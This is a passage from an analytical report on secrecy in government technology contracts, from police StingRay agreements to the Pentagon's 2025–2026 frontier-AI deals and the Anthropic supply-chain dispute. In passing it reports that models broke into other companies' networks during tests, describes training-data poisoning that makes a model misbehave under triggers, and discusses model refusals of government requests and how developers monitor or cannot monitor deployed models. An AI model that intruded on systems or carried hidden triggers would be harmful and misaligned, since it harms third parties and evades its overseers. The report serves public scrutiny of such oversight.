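Tallahassee's police began using a simulator in 2007, but the full text of an FBI agreement became public only in April 2015, after the Erie County ruling. That was about four years after the first press reports of police using StingRays, which Truthdig's *The Federal Government Is Helping Police Nationwide Secretly Exploit Intrusive Technologies* dates to 2011. Some agreements stayed secret longer. CEHRP's *Non-Disclosure Agreements Between FBI and Local Law Enforcement for StingRay*, a collection of the released letters, includes one that Indianapolis signed in January 2012 and that was not released until January 2017. The Delaware State Police told a court that their agreement with Harris did not exist, and dropped that claim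 only after the judge told them to look again.

Defence lawyers, journalists and people who filed records requests did most of the work of uncovering the trackers and the agreements, often with help from judges who insisted on answers. Congress began investigating only after press reports, but it had more access than the others. Committee staff questioned the agencies, obtained copies of the agreements and watched a demonstration of the device. Harris and the FBI seem to have disclosed little until they had to.

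In 2021 the ACLU asked whether the FBI still used such agreements, and the FBI at first refused to confirm or deny that it had any records. After a lawsuit, it released documents that contained no sign of agreements for police purchases after 2018. By 2020 Harris's successor company had announced that it would stop selling simulators to local police. But the FBI still required secrecy from police forces that borrowed its devices. Its terms from May 2020 allow police to use the results only as leads and require them to confirm a location by independent means that a court would accept. If police comply, a judge may see only the confirming evidence and never learn that they used a simulator.

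### Whether the security reason held up

The FBI's prediction that disclosure would make the technology useless looks wrong, at least for disclosure of general facts. In 2015, the Justice Department published an explanation of how simulators work, and the FBI was still lending them to police five years later. The basic idea was hardly a secret anyway. The House committee found similar devices for sale on the Chinese website Alibaba and described a security consultant who had built one into a car. Suspects also already had reason to be careful with their phones, since police could get rough locations from phone companies.

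Some details did deserve protection. The Intercept obtained about 200 pages of Harris manuals, which it described in *Long-Secret Stingray Manuals Detail How Police Can Spy on Phones* (2016). Such instructions could help a criminal operate a simulator as well as avoid one. Even the published testimony in the Andrews case shows that the Hailstorm could not capture a phone in the middle of a call. It is hard to know how much such disclosures have harmed police work, because a suspect who evades a simulator may leave no trace.

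The secrecy also harmed security. Mayer (2018) told Congress that simulators exploit "omissions and mistakes in the trust between mobile devices and cellular towers". Spies and criminals can exploit the same flaws, and people who do not know about a flaw cannot press phone companies to fix it. So security was a reasonable argument for keeping operating manuals and technical settings secret, but a weak one for hiding contracts and prices, and weakest for hiding the fact that police were searching for phones without warrants.

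### Differences from frontier AI

The agreements were sensitive but unclassified, and the buyers were local police forces. By early 2015 the ACLU had counted at least 48 state and local agencies with cell-site simulators, in 20 states and the District of Columbia. Each was subject to a public-records law and to judges who might lose patience with the secrecy, so information could come out in many places. There are far fewer ways for information to come out about a classified contract between one federal department and one AI developer, and judges defer more to officials who cite national security.

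Criminal defendants also had lawyers, a right to see evidence and a strong reason to ask how the police had found them. If an intelligence agency investigates someone because of an AI system's output, that person may never find out or appear in court. Even if the case reached a judge, the evidence would be hard to assess because the model is opaque, whereas a detective could explain the Hailstorm phone tracker in a few minutes of testimony.

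Frontier AI is also easier to examine in one respect. Harris sold its simulators to government agencies, while the leading AI developers sell many of their models to the public, so outside researchers can test those versions themselves. But secrecy about frontier AI can be easier to justify, because disclosure can do more damage. A suspect who learns how a simulator works may escape arrest, while someone who steals a model's weights has the whole system.

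## The Pentagon's contracts with four AI companies

On 14 July 2025, the Pentagon's Chief Digital and Artificial Intelligence Office (CDAO) announced awards to Anthropic, Google, OpenAI and Elon Musk's xAI, each worth up to $200 million. According to CDAO (2025), the awards were intended to develop "agentic AI workflows" for many kinds of military work. In these workflows, a model carries out a series of steps on its own. The Pentagon did not say which missions the awards would support, as Albon reported in *Pentagon taps four commercial tech firms to expand military use of AI* (2025).

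Most of what outsiders now know about the agreements comes from more than 400 pages that The Intercept, a news site, obtained through a FOIA lawsuit and reported on 8 September 2026. By then the companies' tools were already running on classified networks.

### Prototypes instead of ordinary contracts

The Pentagon's notice about OpenAI's award, reproduced in HigherGov's *HQ08832590012*, describes a "fixed amount, prototype, other transaction agreement", although people call the four companies' agreements contracts. An "other transaction" is a legally binding agreement that is not a standard procurement contract, a grant or a cooperative agreement. DAU's *Contracting Cone*, an official guide for Pentagon buyers, explains that the flexible terms of other transactions help the government reach innovative technology and companies that do not usually work for the military.

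Public sources disagree on basic facts about the awards. DefenseScoop's *Experts worry about transparency, unforeseen risks as DOD forges ahead* described all four as contracts under which the Pentagon orders an undetermined amount of work over a fixed period, but the official notice for OpenAI does not match that description. HigherGov's record puts the potential value of OpenAI's agreement at $1,999,999, about a hundredth of the $200 million in the notice, so someone who looked only at the spending data would take it for a small experiment. The record also shows that the agreement began on 16 June 2025, a month before the joint announcement, and that an amendment extended it by a year to June 2027.

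The U.S. Code's *Authority of the Department of Defense to carry out certain prototype projects*, the statute on prototype agreements, requires more scrutiny as the price rises. Above $100 million, the head of the buying office must determine in writing that this type of agreement is essential to the project's success. Above $500 million, a more senior official must approve it and the congressional defence committees must get 30 days' advance notice. The four awards could total $800 million, but each was well below the $500 million threshold for notifying Congress. Nothing suggests that the Pentagon split the work to avoid that notice, since it was dealing with four rival companies.

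The Pentagon can give a company a production deal without another competition if it chose the company competitively for the prototype and the prototype succeeds. It must tell the defence committees if the production deal will cost more than $100 million. A prototype agreement can therefore determine who supplies a system for years, and the Pentagon signs it when it knows least about how well the system works.

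A prototype agreement that pays more than $5 million must normally let the head of the GAO examine the company's records until three years after the last payment. But the requirement does not apply to a company that has made no other agreement in the past year that allows government audits. If a company's only recent government deals were other transactions or cooperative agreements, the GAO can see only the types of records that those deals let the government inspect. The buying office can also waive the requirement if it first explains its reasons to Congress and the GAO. These agreements are meant to attract companies new to government work, which are also the most likely to escape a full audit.

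### The five-year secrecy rule

Companies seeking such agreements have another protection from FOIA under section 4021 of title 10 of the US Code, formerly section 2371. If a company submits proposals, business plans or technical information in confidence while trying to win an agreement, the Pentagon need not release them for five years after it receives them. Disclosure "may not be compelled" during that time, according to the regulation on FindLaw. The Pentagon does not have to show that release would harm anyone.

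The secrecy rule in section 4021, which covers research, very probably also applies to prototypes, which come under section 4022. Under section 4022, the Pentagon carries out prototype projects "under the authority of section 4021". Section 4022 also exempts prototypes from one paragraph of section 4021, but not from the secrecy rule, which suggests that Congress meant the rest to apply. The Department of Defense (2017) guide to prototype agreements has a section on protecting "certain information" from disclosure.

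So the rule probably protected what the four companies submitted to win their awards. It does not cover signed agreements, and The Intercept had asked only for those and their amendments. The site's account of the deletions mentions military secrecy and corporate confidentiality but not this rule, so it is unclear whether the Pentagon used it.

The rule may matter more for a future request. A company trying to win an award has a strong incentive to describe its safety testing in its proposal, and readers could later compare those promises with what the company delivered. But if a company submitted its proposal in spring 2025, the Pentagon could refuse to release it until spring 2030.

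### Whether anyone tested the models first

Days before the July announcement, xAI's model Grok praised Adolf Hitler and called itself "MechaHitler" after an update. DefenseScoop asked the CDAO what it had done before the awards to show that the four models could be trusted for military purposes. An unnamed defence official replied that the department would assess "both the opportunities and risks" of the models as part of prototyping, and that it was "exercising risk management practices throughout the technology lifecycle". The official would not answer follow-up questions.

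The reply describes tests that would follow the awards and mentions none before them. That may be a reasonable way to run an experiment, because an agency can hardly measure a model's performance on military tasks before it has the model and has chosen the tasks. Prototype agreements exist partly to allow such measurement. Heidy Khlaaf, chief AI scientist at the AI Now Institute, a research group critical of the industry, agreed that some experimental projects may not need a formal risk assessment. But she thought this one did, because the announcement referred to "critical national security challenges".

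Khlaaf also argued that an experiment carries its own risks. If the military trains a model further on sensitive data, someone without permission to see the data may be able to extract some of it from the model's answers. An enemy could also have planted material in web pages that a developer collected for training, so that the model misbehaves only in particular circumstances. She said proper testing usually takes much longer than the time available before these awards, and noted that the Pentagon had recently halved its office for testing new systems.

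Jack Shanahan, a retired Air Force lieutenant general and the first head of the Pentagon's Joint Artificial Intelligence Center, was milder. He had no objection to officials experimenting with the models, but thought they needed good evidence from both the companies' internal tests and the government's own before relying on them in operations. When he ran the centre, he kept sensitive details from reporters but discussed testing in general terms, because "I owe it to people to talk about this." He called the official's vague answer a "missed opportunity".

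Shanahan also wanted to know whether the companies had given the government their model weights, which would let it examine the models far more closely. Anthropic told DefenseScoop that it does not share its weights. It said it does "rigorous safety testing" and cited an international certification for its AI management and good scores on public rankings. It gave no details of any tests for the Pentagon. The other three companies did not respond.

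Neither the Pentagon nor any of the companies would say what had happened before the awards. They may have been protecting test results, or there may have been no tests to describe, and their silence does not show which. The question had become more important by 27 February 2026, when OpenAI reached its agreement for classified networks, just over eight months after its prototype work began.

### What the released pages show

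The Intercept sued with help from Legal Advocates for Safe Science and Technology, a nonprofit group. The site is in a separate dispute with OpenAI, which it sued in 2024 for using its articles to train ChatGPT. Most of the pages concern the 2025 agreements and their amendments. One document covers OpenAI's later move onto classified networks, and in September The Intercept was still waiting for the equivalent documents from the other companies.

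The Intercept's *AI Giants Work Hand-in-Hand With the Pentagon, Contracts Reveal* describes a much closer relationship than a software sale. All four agreements have a section on "information sharing". The Pentagon may give the companies data for measuring how well a model does military tasks, briefings on missions and threats, and its plans for adopting AI. In return, the companies brief the Pentagon on how their models perform and where they expect the technology to go. Google was also to report on how adversaries use AI. Some of these briefings are classified. Engineers and policy experts from each company also join Pentagon staff in tabletop exercises, where they talk through an imagined crisis.

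The companies also advise the Pentagon on its frontier AI strategy, to help it deliver the technology to the armed forces and expand its use. Developers know a lot that the Pentagon needs to hear, including which tasks their models still do badly. But they also earn more if the Pentagon adopts AI faster. None of their advice is public, so outsiders cannot check how much it reflected their expertise and how much their financial interest.

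Under the amended OpenAI agreement of 27 February, the company will also place engineers with the military to help staff set up and use its system. The engineers "can be deployed to warfighting support settings", including the combatant commands, which run American military operations around the world. Sophia Goodfriend, a Cambridge researcher who studies AI in war, told The Intercept that this seemed to be the first time anyone had described the extent of the collaboration "in explicit terms".

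The companies' involvement in military work was never a secret. The Pentagon's notice in June 2025 said that OpenAI would build prototypes for "warfighting and enterprise domains". OpenAI's announcement used milder language, and GovConWire's *OpenAI Books $200M DOD OTA for Frontier AI Prototyping Work* lists the uses it described, such as analysing purchasing data and defending against cyberattacks. The lawsuit revealed how much the companies and the Pentagon tell each other. On paper at least, the developers tell the Pentagon more than Deeks's account of secretive contractors would suggest, so on these subjects the main barrier to information is between the partners and everyone else.

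The partners do not share everything, however. When Bloomberg News asked Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, whether the military had used the company's tools in an American airstrike that killed 120 schoolchildren in Iran, Amodei did not know. A company can place engineers with a customer and brief the customer's strategists without learning how the customer used the model on a given day.

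### Risk forecasts from the companies

Under the agreements, the companies also supply "risk forecasting, and threat ideation exercises", meaning predictions of the dangers their next models might bring. The reason stated in the contracts is that "Frontier AI labs have advanced risk forecasting tradecraft". The Pentagon hopes their help will let it avoid strategic surprise.

Khlaaf, a former safety engineer at OpenAI, objected to this in The Intercept. She doubted that the companies were fit for the job because OpenAI and Anthropic had recently disclosed that their models broke into other companies' networks during tests. She thought the companies had so far given little evidence for their forecasts and tended to stress risks that suit them, such as an AI arms race, which can be a reason to buy more AI. Her main objection was that companies have a conflict of interest when they report on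 the risks of their own products, and she wanted independent assessments instead.

The companies hardly answered her. Anthropic, Google and xAI did not comment on their agreements. OpenAI's spokesperson, Nate Evans, said its tools support "legitimate national security work" and refuse uses that cross the company's published limits. He said the signed agreement contains the same limits. Evans addressed worries about surveillance and autonomous weapons, but not who should judge the risks.

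The Pentagon still has good reason to ask for forecasts, because a developer sees its next model months before anyone else can test it. Khlaaf's objection is strongest if the forecasts replace independent tests, and the released pages do not show whether they do.

The choice also affects what the public can find out later, because Exemption 4 applies much more readily to a company's forecast than to a test the government runs itself. The more the Pentagon relies on the companies for evidence about risk, the more of that evidence it can withhold as company information, even when a forecast would mainly show that officials ignored a warning.

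### What the government blacked out

Many of the released pages are heavily redacted. The most important redactions concern the "deliverables", the things the Pentagon is paying for. New versions of the contract added deliverables as the project grew, and the government blacked out the descriptions, citing both military secrecy and corporate confidentiality.

Either reason could be sound. From a description of a tool for finding mobile missile launchers, an enemy could learn what to hide, and a rival company could learn what OpenAI or Google was building. But a requester has to defeat both reasons, which makes these deletions the closest match in the papers to a case where both partners must agree before anything is released. Outsiders can't tell whether both reasons apply to the same words or whether only one justifies the deletions.

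The government blacked out everything under the heading "System Oversight" in the February amendment to OpenAI's agreement. The heading could refer to military staff checking the model's output or to OpenAI checking how the military uses the model. OpenAI has said publicly that it keeps control of its safety software and that its staff with security clearances are involved. If the section contains those arrangements, the public already knows roughly what was deleted. If the arrangements are weaker than OpenAI has said, the deletion hides that discrepancy as well as the Pentagon's secrets.

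Some of the oversight section may deserve secrecy, because precise details of what triggers an alarm would help someone inside or outside the military avoid setting it off. It is less clear why it would be dangerous to disclose who does the checking, how often, and whether they can stop the system. The Google and xAI papers released so far contain no oversight section. Those companies may have agreed to less oversight, but their agreements for classified networks have not yet come out.

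Congress has also had trouble making the terms public. On 1 May 2026 the Pentagon announced agreements with eight companies to put their AI on classified networks. In July, the Office of Senator Elizabeth Warren (2026) released letters to the Pentagon and seven companies, including Google, Microsoft and Amazon Web Services, urging the companies to publish their contracts in full. Her office said the Pentagon had released "almost no information" about the limits the contracts contained. Warren could not, on her own, compel any of the companies to publish them.

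### The dispute over "minimal refusal rates"

Developers train their models to refuse some requests. A model built for the public might refuse to explain how a nerve agent affects the body, which an army doctor may need to know, so a military buyer has a legitimate reason to want fewer refusals. But refusals are also one of the main ways a developer enforces its own limits on use. Albergotti reported in *How OpenAI got comfortable with the Pentagon using ChatGPT* (2026) that in early February 2026 the Pentagon was pressing OpenAI to make ChatGPT available for "all lawful uses". Those terms would have kept the company from adding its own restrictions.

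The documents The Intercept received include P00003, an expanded version of OpenAI's prototype agreement. *The Pentagon Asked OpenAI for Artificial Intelligence Designed to Rarely Say No* (Biddle, 2026) reports that P00003 calls for a custom model with "minimal refusal rates". A separate document, which OpenAI and the government signed on 6 February, indicates that OpenAI accepted the contents of P00003 that day. The Intercept had asked the Pentagon for final agreements and not drafts, and none of the pages it received were marked as drafts.

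Before publishing, The Intercept asked whether the document with the clause was the final agreement. The Justice Department lawyer representing the Pentagon in the lawsuit said it was the signed and executed version. The Intercept then contacted OpenAI. Hours after giving the first answer, the lawyer told the site to disregard it because the department needed more time to look into the matter. Trevor Tiedeman, a Pentagon official, then suggested to the site that there might be "some stray voltage or wires crossing" between the released papers and the real contract.

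OpenAI's denial was more definite. Evans said the company had "never agreed" to such language. He said the released version of P00003 was an early Pentagon draft, and that the Pentagon removed the phrase before anyone signed, after OpenAI rejected it. A Pentagon spokesperson, Jacob Bliss, said the phrase appears in no active contract with OpenAI, according to Direct Message News' *The Pentagon asked OpenAI for 'minimal refusal rates' in a $200M contract* (2026). Bliss's statement is narrower than Evans's because it does not cover a contract that has since been replaced.

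OpenAI's denial is plausible. A draft and the final version can carry the same number, which would explain why a signed page refers to P00003. A false denial would also be risky because an ongoing lawsuit could reveal the real text. But the terms of the request, the lack of any draft mark, and the statement by the government's own lawyer count against the denial. If OpenAI is right, the Pentagon released the wrong document and its lawyer then vouched for it.

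Only OpenAI and the Pentagon have the signed version, and both would be embarrassed if the clause were in it. Either could largely settle the argument by publishing the matching page. There is no obvious security reason not to, since the disputed wording is already public and the rest of the page could stay blacked out. OpenAI published some terms of its February agreement when critics attacked it, but outsiders can't tell how free it is to publish more without seeing the full contract. The judge could also read the original in private. No later release from the lawsuit seems to have been reported by early December 2026.

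The episode does not fit mutual shielding perfectly, because each side exposed something about the other. The government, apparently by mistake, released a document that embarrassed OpenAI. OpenAI then defended itself by confirming that the Pentagon had asked for the clause. The two eventually gave the same account, but only after much had become public.

Even the final contract would not show how the military's model behaves. Direct Message News points out that a developer can easily adjust how often a model refuses requests, so OpenAI could supply one that rarely refuses without any clause requiring it. Khlaaf took the phrase to mean "little or no safeguards". Checking whether that describes the model in use would require giving the military and public versions the same requests and counting the refusals, but outside researchers can test only the public version. Three days after The Intercept's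 report, *DOD poised to move all classified AI workloads off Anthropic by October* (Vincent, 2026) described the first deployments of frontier models tuned for the military.

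## The dispute between Anthropic and the Pentagon

US defence and intelligence agencies have used Claude, Anthropic's family of models, since 2024. The partnership broke down in February 2026 because Anthropic would not let the military use Claude for every lawful purpose. The dispute gave each side reasons to publish information that both had kept private, so the case is a good test of how much secrecy depends on good relations between partners.

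### From the first talks to the ban

The *Order on Cross Motions for Summary Judgment* (2026), written by Judge Lin of the U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California, recounts the history, most of it undisputed. From March 2025 the Pentagon used Claude Gov, a version of Claude for national security work, through other companies' platforms. Anthropic's terms allowed offensive cyber operations and the analysis of foreign intelligence, but they had always banned lethal autonomous warfare and mass surveillance of Americans. The Pentagon did not treat the bans as a security risk at the time, and while they were in force it cleared Anthropic to work on Top Secret projects after an 18-month review.

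In autumn 2025 the two sides began discussing the use of Claude on GenAI.mil, the Pentagon's platform for unclassified AI work. The Pentagon told Anthropic to drop all its restrictions and accept a clause allowing "all lawful uses". Anthropic dropped most of them but kept the two bans. The same disagreement delayed a follow-up deal for classified networks, according to The Intercept. From 4 December Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, exchanged emails and draft clauses with Emil Michael, the under secretary for research and engineering. On 9 January 2026 Secretary of War Pete Hegseth ordered officials to put an "any lawful use" clause into every Pentagon AI contract.

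Hegseth met Amodei on 24 February and gave him until 5 p.m. on 27 February to agree. If Anthropic refused, the Pentagon would label it a "supply chain risk" and shut it out of government work. Or it might obtain Claude without the restrictions by using the Defense Production Act, which lets the government compel companies to supply what national defence needs. Amodei publicly refused on 26 February.

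At 3:47 p.m. the next day, before the deadline, President Trump ordered every federal agency to stop using Anthropic's technology, giving the Pentagon and others six months to phase it out. A little over an hour later, Hegseth announced the designation and barred military contractors from doing any business with the company. By then the Pentagon had agreed on a framework with OpenAI, according to New York Times reporting that thezvi quotes in *Secretary of War Tweets That Anthropic is Now a Supply Chain Risk*.

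Hegseth signed the formal designation on 3 March, relying on a memo in which Michael called Anthropic an unacceptable threat. The next morning Michael emailed Amodei about the latest contract wording, writing, "I think we are very close here." Anthropic received the designation letter that day.

### The arguments over "all lawful purposes"

Hegseth argued that elected leaders should decide how the armed forces fight, within the law, and that Anthropic was trying to "seize veto power" over their decisions. A supplier's own limits also cause practical trouble, because a commander who interprets a phrase like "mass surveillance" differently from the supplier could lose a tool in the middle of an operation. Michael said Anthropic's leaders had told him on 4 December that the Pentagon would have to call the company in real time to get an exception to either ban. Anthropic may have meant this as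 flexibility, but an officer might understandably not want to depend on reaching the company during an operation.

Anthropic also trains its own rules into its models, and these had already blocked some government requests. In 2025 Claude refused requests from the Centers for Disease Control and Prevention, the US public health agency, which was using the ordinary commercial version. Then an Anthropic executive questioned a contractor about the use of Claude in a military operation abroad. Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Loses D.C. Circuit Case Over Claude Supply Label* (2026) says media reports identified the operation as the capture of Venezuela's president, Nicolás Maduro, on 3 January. Michael wrote that the executive's question raised "material doubts" about whether Anthropic would make its software stop working. *AFPI Responds to Federal Court's Ruling* (Thayer, 2026) defends the Pentagon on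 similar grounds, saying that a supplier creates "operational uncertainty" when it reserves control over lawful military uses.

Amodei agreed that the Pentagon makes military decisions, and said Anthropic had never objected to a particular operation. He defended the surveillance ban on the grounds that the law has not kept up with AI. Amodei (2026), *Statement from Dario Amodei on our discussions with the Department of War*, points out that the government can buy records of Americans' movements, web browsing and associations without a warrant. A capable model could combine millions of these records into a full picture of anyone's life, and a promise to obey the law would not prevent that.

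Amodei objected to using today's models in fully autonomous weapons mainly because he thought they make too many mistakes to choose and attack targets without a human. He thought such weapons might one day prove critical to national defence. He said Anthropic had offered to work with the Pentagon on making the models more reliable, but that the Pentagon had not accepted.

Anthropic had a stronger case on weapons than on surveillance. A developer usually knows better than its customer how its model fails, so the Pentagon had good reason to listen to a warning about reliability. Legislators should decide how much surveillance a democracy allows, and Anthropic's best argument was that they had not yet done so. A company may still decline to sell a product for a purpose it opposes, and Amodei repeatedly offered to help the Pentagon move to another supplier. The lawsuits were about whether the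 government could do more than change suppliers.

### Two laws and two rulings

Hegseth had used two statutes, so on 9 March Anthropic sued in two courts. The older statute covers the risk that an "adversary" may sabotage or subvert a national security system. The other, the Federal Acquisition Supply Chain Security Act of 2018, covers the risk that "any person" may sabotage or "otherwise manipulate" a product. Challenges under the 2018 act go straight to the D.C. Circuit, a federal appeals court in Washington.

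On 26 March, Judge Lin in California suspended the president's order, Hegseth's ban and the designation under the older law. On 27 August, she ruled for Anthropic on most of its claims. She found that the government had violated the First Amendment by punishing the company for criticising it in public, and had given the company no chance to respond beforehand. She relied partly on Michael's memo, which listed Anthropic's "increasingly hostile manner through the press" among the reasons the company posed a greater risk than before. She also noted that the government kept discussing Mythos, a newer Anthropic model, with the company after calling it a threat.

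The D.C. Circuit sided with the Pentagon. On 8 April it declined to suspend the designation under the 2018 law while the case was pending. According to Clearinghouse's *Anthropic PBC v. United States Department of War*, the judges weighed a "relatively contained risk of financial harm" to one company against interfering with military supply during a war. On 25 September they upheld the designation by two votes to one. Judge Katsas wrote in the D.C. Circuit's *Anthropic PBC v. United States Department of War* (2026) that the Pentagon had excluded Anthropic for refusing an essential contract term, not for its views on regulation. The majority thought Anthropic's motives, however good, were irrelevant under the 2018 law. Judge Henderson, dissenting, thought Congress had meant the law to cover deceptive sabotage, not a contractor's open enforcement of restrictions the government disliked.

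The Pentagon's exclusion of Claude therefore stands for now. On 13 October, Anthropic asked the full D.C. Circuit to rehear the case, arguing that the ruling gives the secretary "virtually unchecked power" over contractors (Bot Mutiny, *Anthropic Seeks D.C. Circuit Rehearing on Pentagon Label*, 2026). The request was still pending on 20 November, when Morse predicted in *The D.C. Circuit Curbed Pro-executive Panels Before. Is Anthropic's Case Next?* (2026) that the court would probably grant it.

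The Pentagon moved most of its classified work to other suppliers without waiting for the courts. Vincent reported that Michael told reporters on 10 September that about 90% of the work had moved and the rest would follow by the end of the month. All the work on Maven, a military intelligence and targeting system made by Palantir, had moved months earlier. Michael said Maven's users preferred the newer versions of ChatGPT and found xAI's Grok much faster. He also admitted that the Pentagon had been wrong to rely on a single model, regardless of who was right in the dispute.

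The courts disagree about why the Pentagon acted against Anthropic, and this affects how much other suppliers will be willing to reveal. If Judge Lin is right, the Pentagon punished Anthropic largely for arguing in public, which gives other companies a reason to keep their own disputes quiet. In the D.C. Circuit's view, Anthropic would have lost the work even if it had refused privately. A supplier deciding whether to speak out can't be sure which court is right, and Anthropic said the ban could cost it billions of dollars in revenue in 2026 alone. Trade associations told the California court that their members feared similar treatment.

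### What the quarrel made public

A court reviewing a government decision normally requires the agency to produce the documents behind it. The Pentagon's file included Michael's memo and 46 pages from the negotiations, mostly emails with Amodei. By early July, reporters were writing about the emails, including Constantin (2026) in *Anthropic*. Amodei discussed in the emails how Claude behaves as well as what Anthropic wanted. For example, Anthropic worried that Claude might collect more information about Americans than its user intended.

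The Pentagon also had to defend its claims in court. In his four-page memo, Michael warned that Anthropic might use "backdoors" to disable Claude during a battle. Anthropic produced evidence that it had no such access, and the government offered nothing to rebut it. Government lawyers then conceded that Claude was no riskier in itself than any other "black box" model. If the Pentagon had quietly let the contract lapse, outsiders would probably never have seen the memo or learned how little evidence supported it.

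In 2025, neither the Pentagon nor Anthropic would fully answer whether anyone tests these models before the military uses them. In court, Anthropic said that cloud companies and the Pentagon evaluate each new version of Claude before approving it for operations, comparing its answers with those of earlier models and of people. The evidence includes no test results, and it concerns models about to go into use, so it doesn't show what testing, if any, the Pentagon did before the 2025 awards.

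On 4 March a news site published a leaked message that Amodei had sent to staff on the day of the ban, in which he called the safeguards in OpenAI's deal "safety theater". In Amodei (2026), *Where things stand with the Department of War*, he apologised for the message's tone and said the company had not leaked it.

Each side mostly released what helped its case, and neither had a reason to publish how well Claude performed on missions or what it did in Venezuela. The judges did not need this information because the dispute was about contract terms and motives. The Pentagon was also slow to share its reasoning with Anthropic. Anthropic (2026) told the appeals court that it did not receive the written determination until 19 March, ten days after it sued.

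### The clauses OpenAI published

On 27 February OpenAI reached an agreement with the Pentagon for classified networks, which its chief executive, Sam Altman, called "definitely rushed". Many AI researchers and policy experts criticised the agreement. The company defended itself on 28 February in *Our agreement with the Department of War* (2026), which set out three "red lines": no mass domestic surveillance, no directing of autonomous weapons, and no high-stakes automated decisions such as those in a "social credit" system.

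The post quoted some of the contract, and the quoted clauses are narrower than the red lines. They let the Pentagon use the system "for all lawful purposes". The system may not "independently direct autonomous weapons" where the law or Pentagon policy requires human control. As written, this allows it to direct them where neither requires such control. The ban on high-stakes decisions likewise applies only where the law or Pentagon policy requires a person's approval. Another clause bans "unconstrained monitoring" of Americans' private information but does not define what would count as a constraint.

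This wording probably explains why OpenAI could sign when Anthropic could not. The first version mostly restated limits that law or policy already imposed, so the Pentagon did not have to give up its principle. OpenAI said it did not know why Anthropic had failed to reach the same deal. It had asked the Pentagon to offer the same terms to every developer, and it opposed calling Anthropic a supply chain risk.

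*OpenAI's Pentagon deal raises new questions about AI and mass surveillance* (Nolan, 2026) collected the main objections. Samir Jain of the Center for Democracy & Technology, a civil liberties group, said the government could lawfully buy huge amounts of data about Americans and have AI analyse it, which would amount to mass surveillance. Mike Masnick, founder of the blog Techdirt, pointed to Executive Order 12333, one of the authorities named in the contract. It allows agencies to collect communications abroad, which can include Americans' messages.

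An OpenAI executive had reportedly said that the contract did not cover work under Title 50, the part of US law that governs most of what the CIA and the NSA do. But the Defense Intelligence Agency does some of its work under Title 10, which governs the military, and could analyse purchased data under that title.

On 2 March OpenAI published two added clauses that prohibit the intentional use of its system for domestic surveillance, including "deliberate tracking" of Americans with purchased data. The clauses answer much of Jain's objection and seem close to what Anthropic had wanted on surveillance. But the words "intentional" and "deliberate" leave room for surveillance that officials could describe as a by-product of foreign intelligence work.

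Most of what OpenAI left out of its post concerns enforcement. OpenAI said that it would keep control of its safety software and involve cleared staff, and that the model would run only in the cloud. It also said the Pentagon had agreed to keep the system from intelligence agencies such as the NSA unless the Pentagon and OpenAI signed a new agreement. The post quotes no clause for any of these promises.

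OpenAI also claimed that the limits would hold even if laws or policies later changed. But the published text ties only one Pentagon policy to a particular version, a 2023 directive on autonomous weapons, and Jain saw nothing in the original clauses to stop the others from changing. The contract may well contain the missing guarantees, perhaps in the oversight section that the government blacked out, but outsiders cannot verify this.

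Even less is known about the agreements Google and xAI reached for classified networks soon after Anthropic's talks failed. Both companies probably accepted the "any lawful use" clause, since Hegseth had ordered it for every AI contract and told Amodei that other suppliers had never raised Anthropic's concerns. It is unclear whether either got anything like OpenAI's added clauses on surveillance. The released papers on Google's earlier agreement mention seminars on "responsible AI", which would teach good practice but not limit how the government uses the AI.

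### What a developer can see on a classified network

According to The Intercept's account of the contracts, The Wall Street Journal reported in March that US Central Command was using Claude in the bombing of Iran, including to identify targets. Amodei did not know whether Anthropic's tools had played a part in the strike on the schoolchildren, which is consistent with how the company delivers Claude. Anthropic gives the model to the Pentagon or a main contractor, and after testing, the model runs on systems that Anthropic cannot enter. The company cannot read the prompts, change the model, switch it off or send a software patch. To change how Claude behaves, it has to train and supply a new version.

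OpenAI, by contrast, says it will run classifiers (smaller programs that check how people are using the main model) to "independently verify" that nobody crosses its red lines.

| | Claude Gov, according to Judge Lin's order | OpenAI's system, according to OpenAI |
|---|---|---|
| Monitoring | A program gives each prompt a risk score, which Anthropic cannot see | OpenAI runs and updates classifiers |
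| Power to intervene | None for Anthropic, and the scoring program cannot block anything | OpenAI controls the safety software; the post does not explain what happens after an alert |
| The developer's staff | Respond to the Pentagon's feedback and requests | Cleared engineers help the government, with cleared safety researchers "in the loop" |
| Limits on use | Contract terms that Anthropic has no technical means to enforce | Contract terms, backed by the safety software |

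Anthropic won in California partly by proving that it could neither monitor nor control Claude on military systems. The same evidence shows that its two bans depended on the Pentagon's good faith. OpenAI may have more control, but the D.C. Circuit saw a supplier's control as a risk. The majority rejected Anthropic's argument that it had no remote off switch, reasoning that the company shapes each new version through training and that the Pentagon cannot keep using old ones. By that reasoning, a supplier that can update its safety software while the military is using the model might look even riskier.

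Training can enforce some limits without monitoring, because a model that has learned to refuse a request will refuse it on any network. This works best when the request reveals its purpose, as a request for help making a nerve agent would. It works badly for surveillance. If an analyst gives the model a list of phone locations and asks who meets whom, the list may not show whether the phones belong to Americans or whether the government bought the data. OpenAI's classifiers might spot a pattern across thousands of such requests, but they could miss these facts too.

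OpenAI also argues that a cloud model cannot power a fully autonomous weapon, because the model would need to run on the weapon itself. Running the model only in the cloud does rule out its use in a drone that has to work without a connection. But a cloud model could still choose targets and send them to a weapon, so the contract and the classifiers would have to prevent that.

Reports cited in the America First Policy Institute's *In Claude We Trust?* suggest that Anthropic was unaware of Claude's role in the Venezuelan operation. When an Anthropic executive asked the contractor a question, the Pentagon counted it as evidence of hostility. Judge Lin found nothing in the file to show whether the executive was worried about ethics, the law or Claude's ability to do the job. Amodei had also told the Pentagon, before the ban, that the company had no objection. The D.C. Circuit accepted that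 the episode had left officials unsure whether Claude would work when they needed it. They may have been right to worry, but the Pentagon's reaction gives other developers a reason not to ask how the military uses their models.

Security clearances solve only part of the problem. A cleared OpenAI engineer may still not see the details of a mission, and one who did discover a breach could not describe it in public or to uncleared colleagues. OpenAI says it could end the contract if the Pentagon broke the terms, but it would first have to learn of the breach, and it might not be able to tell outsiders why it had left.

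## The unpublished US framework for reviewing new models

The disputes over Claude and ChatGPT concern models that the Pentagon buys. Since June 2026 the US government has also had a programme for reviewing new models before release, whether or not it plans to buy them. It showed the programme's rules to large AI companies in August, but refused to release any part of them when a nonprofit group sued for a copy.

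### The order of 2 June

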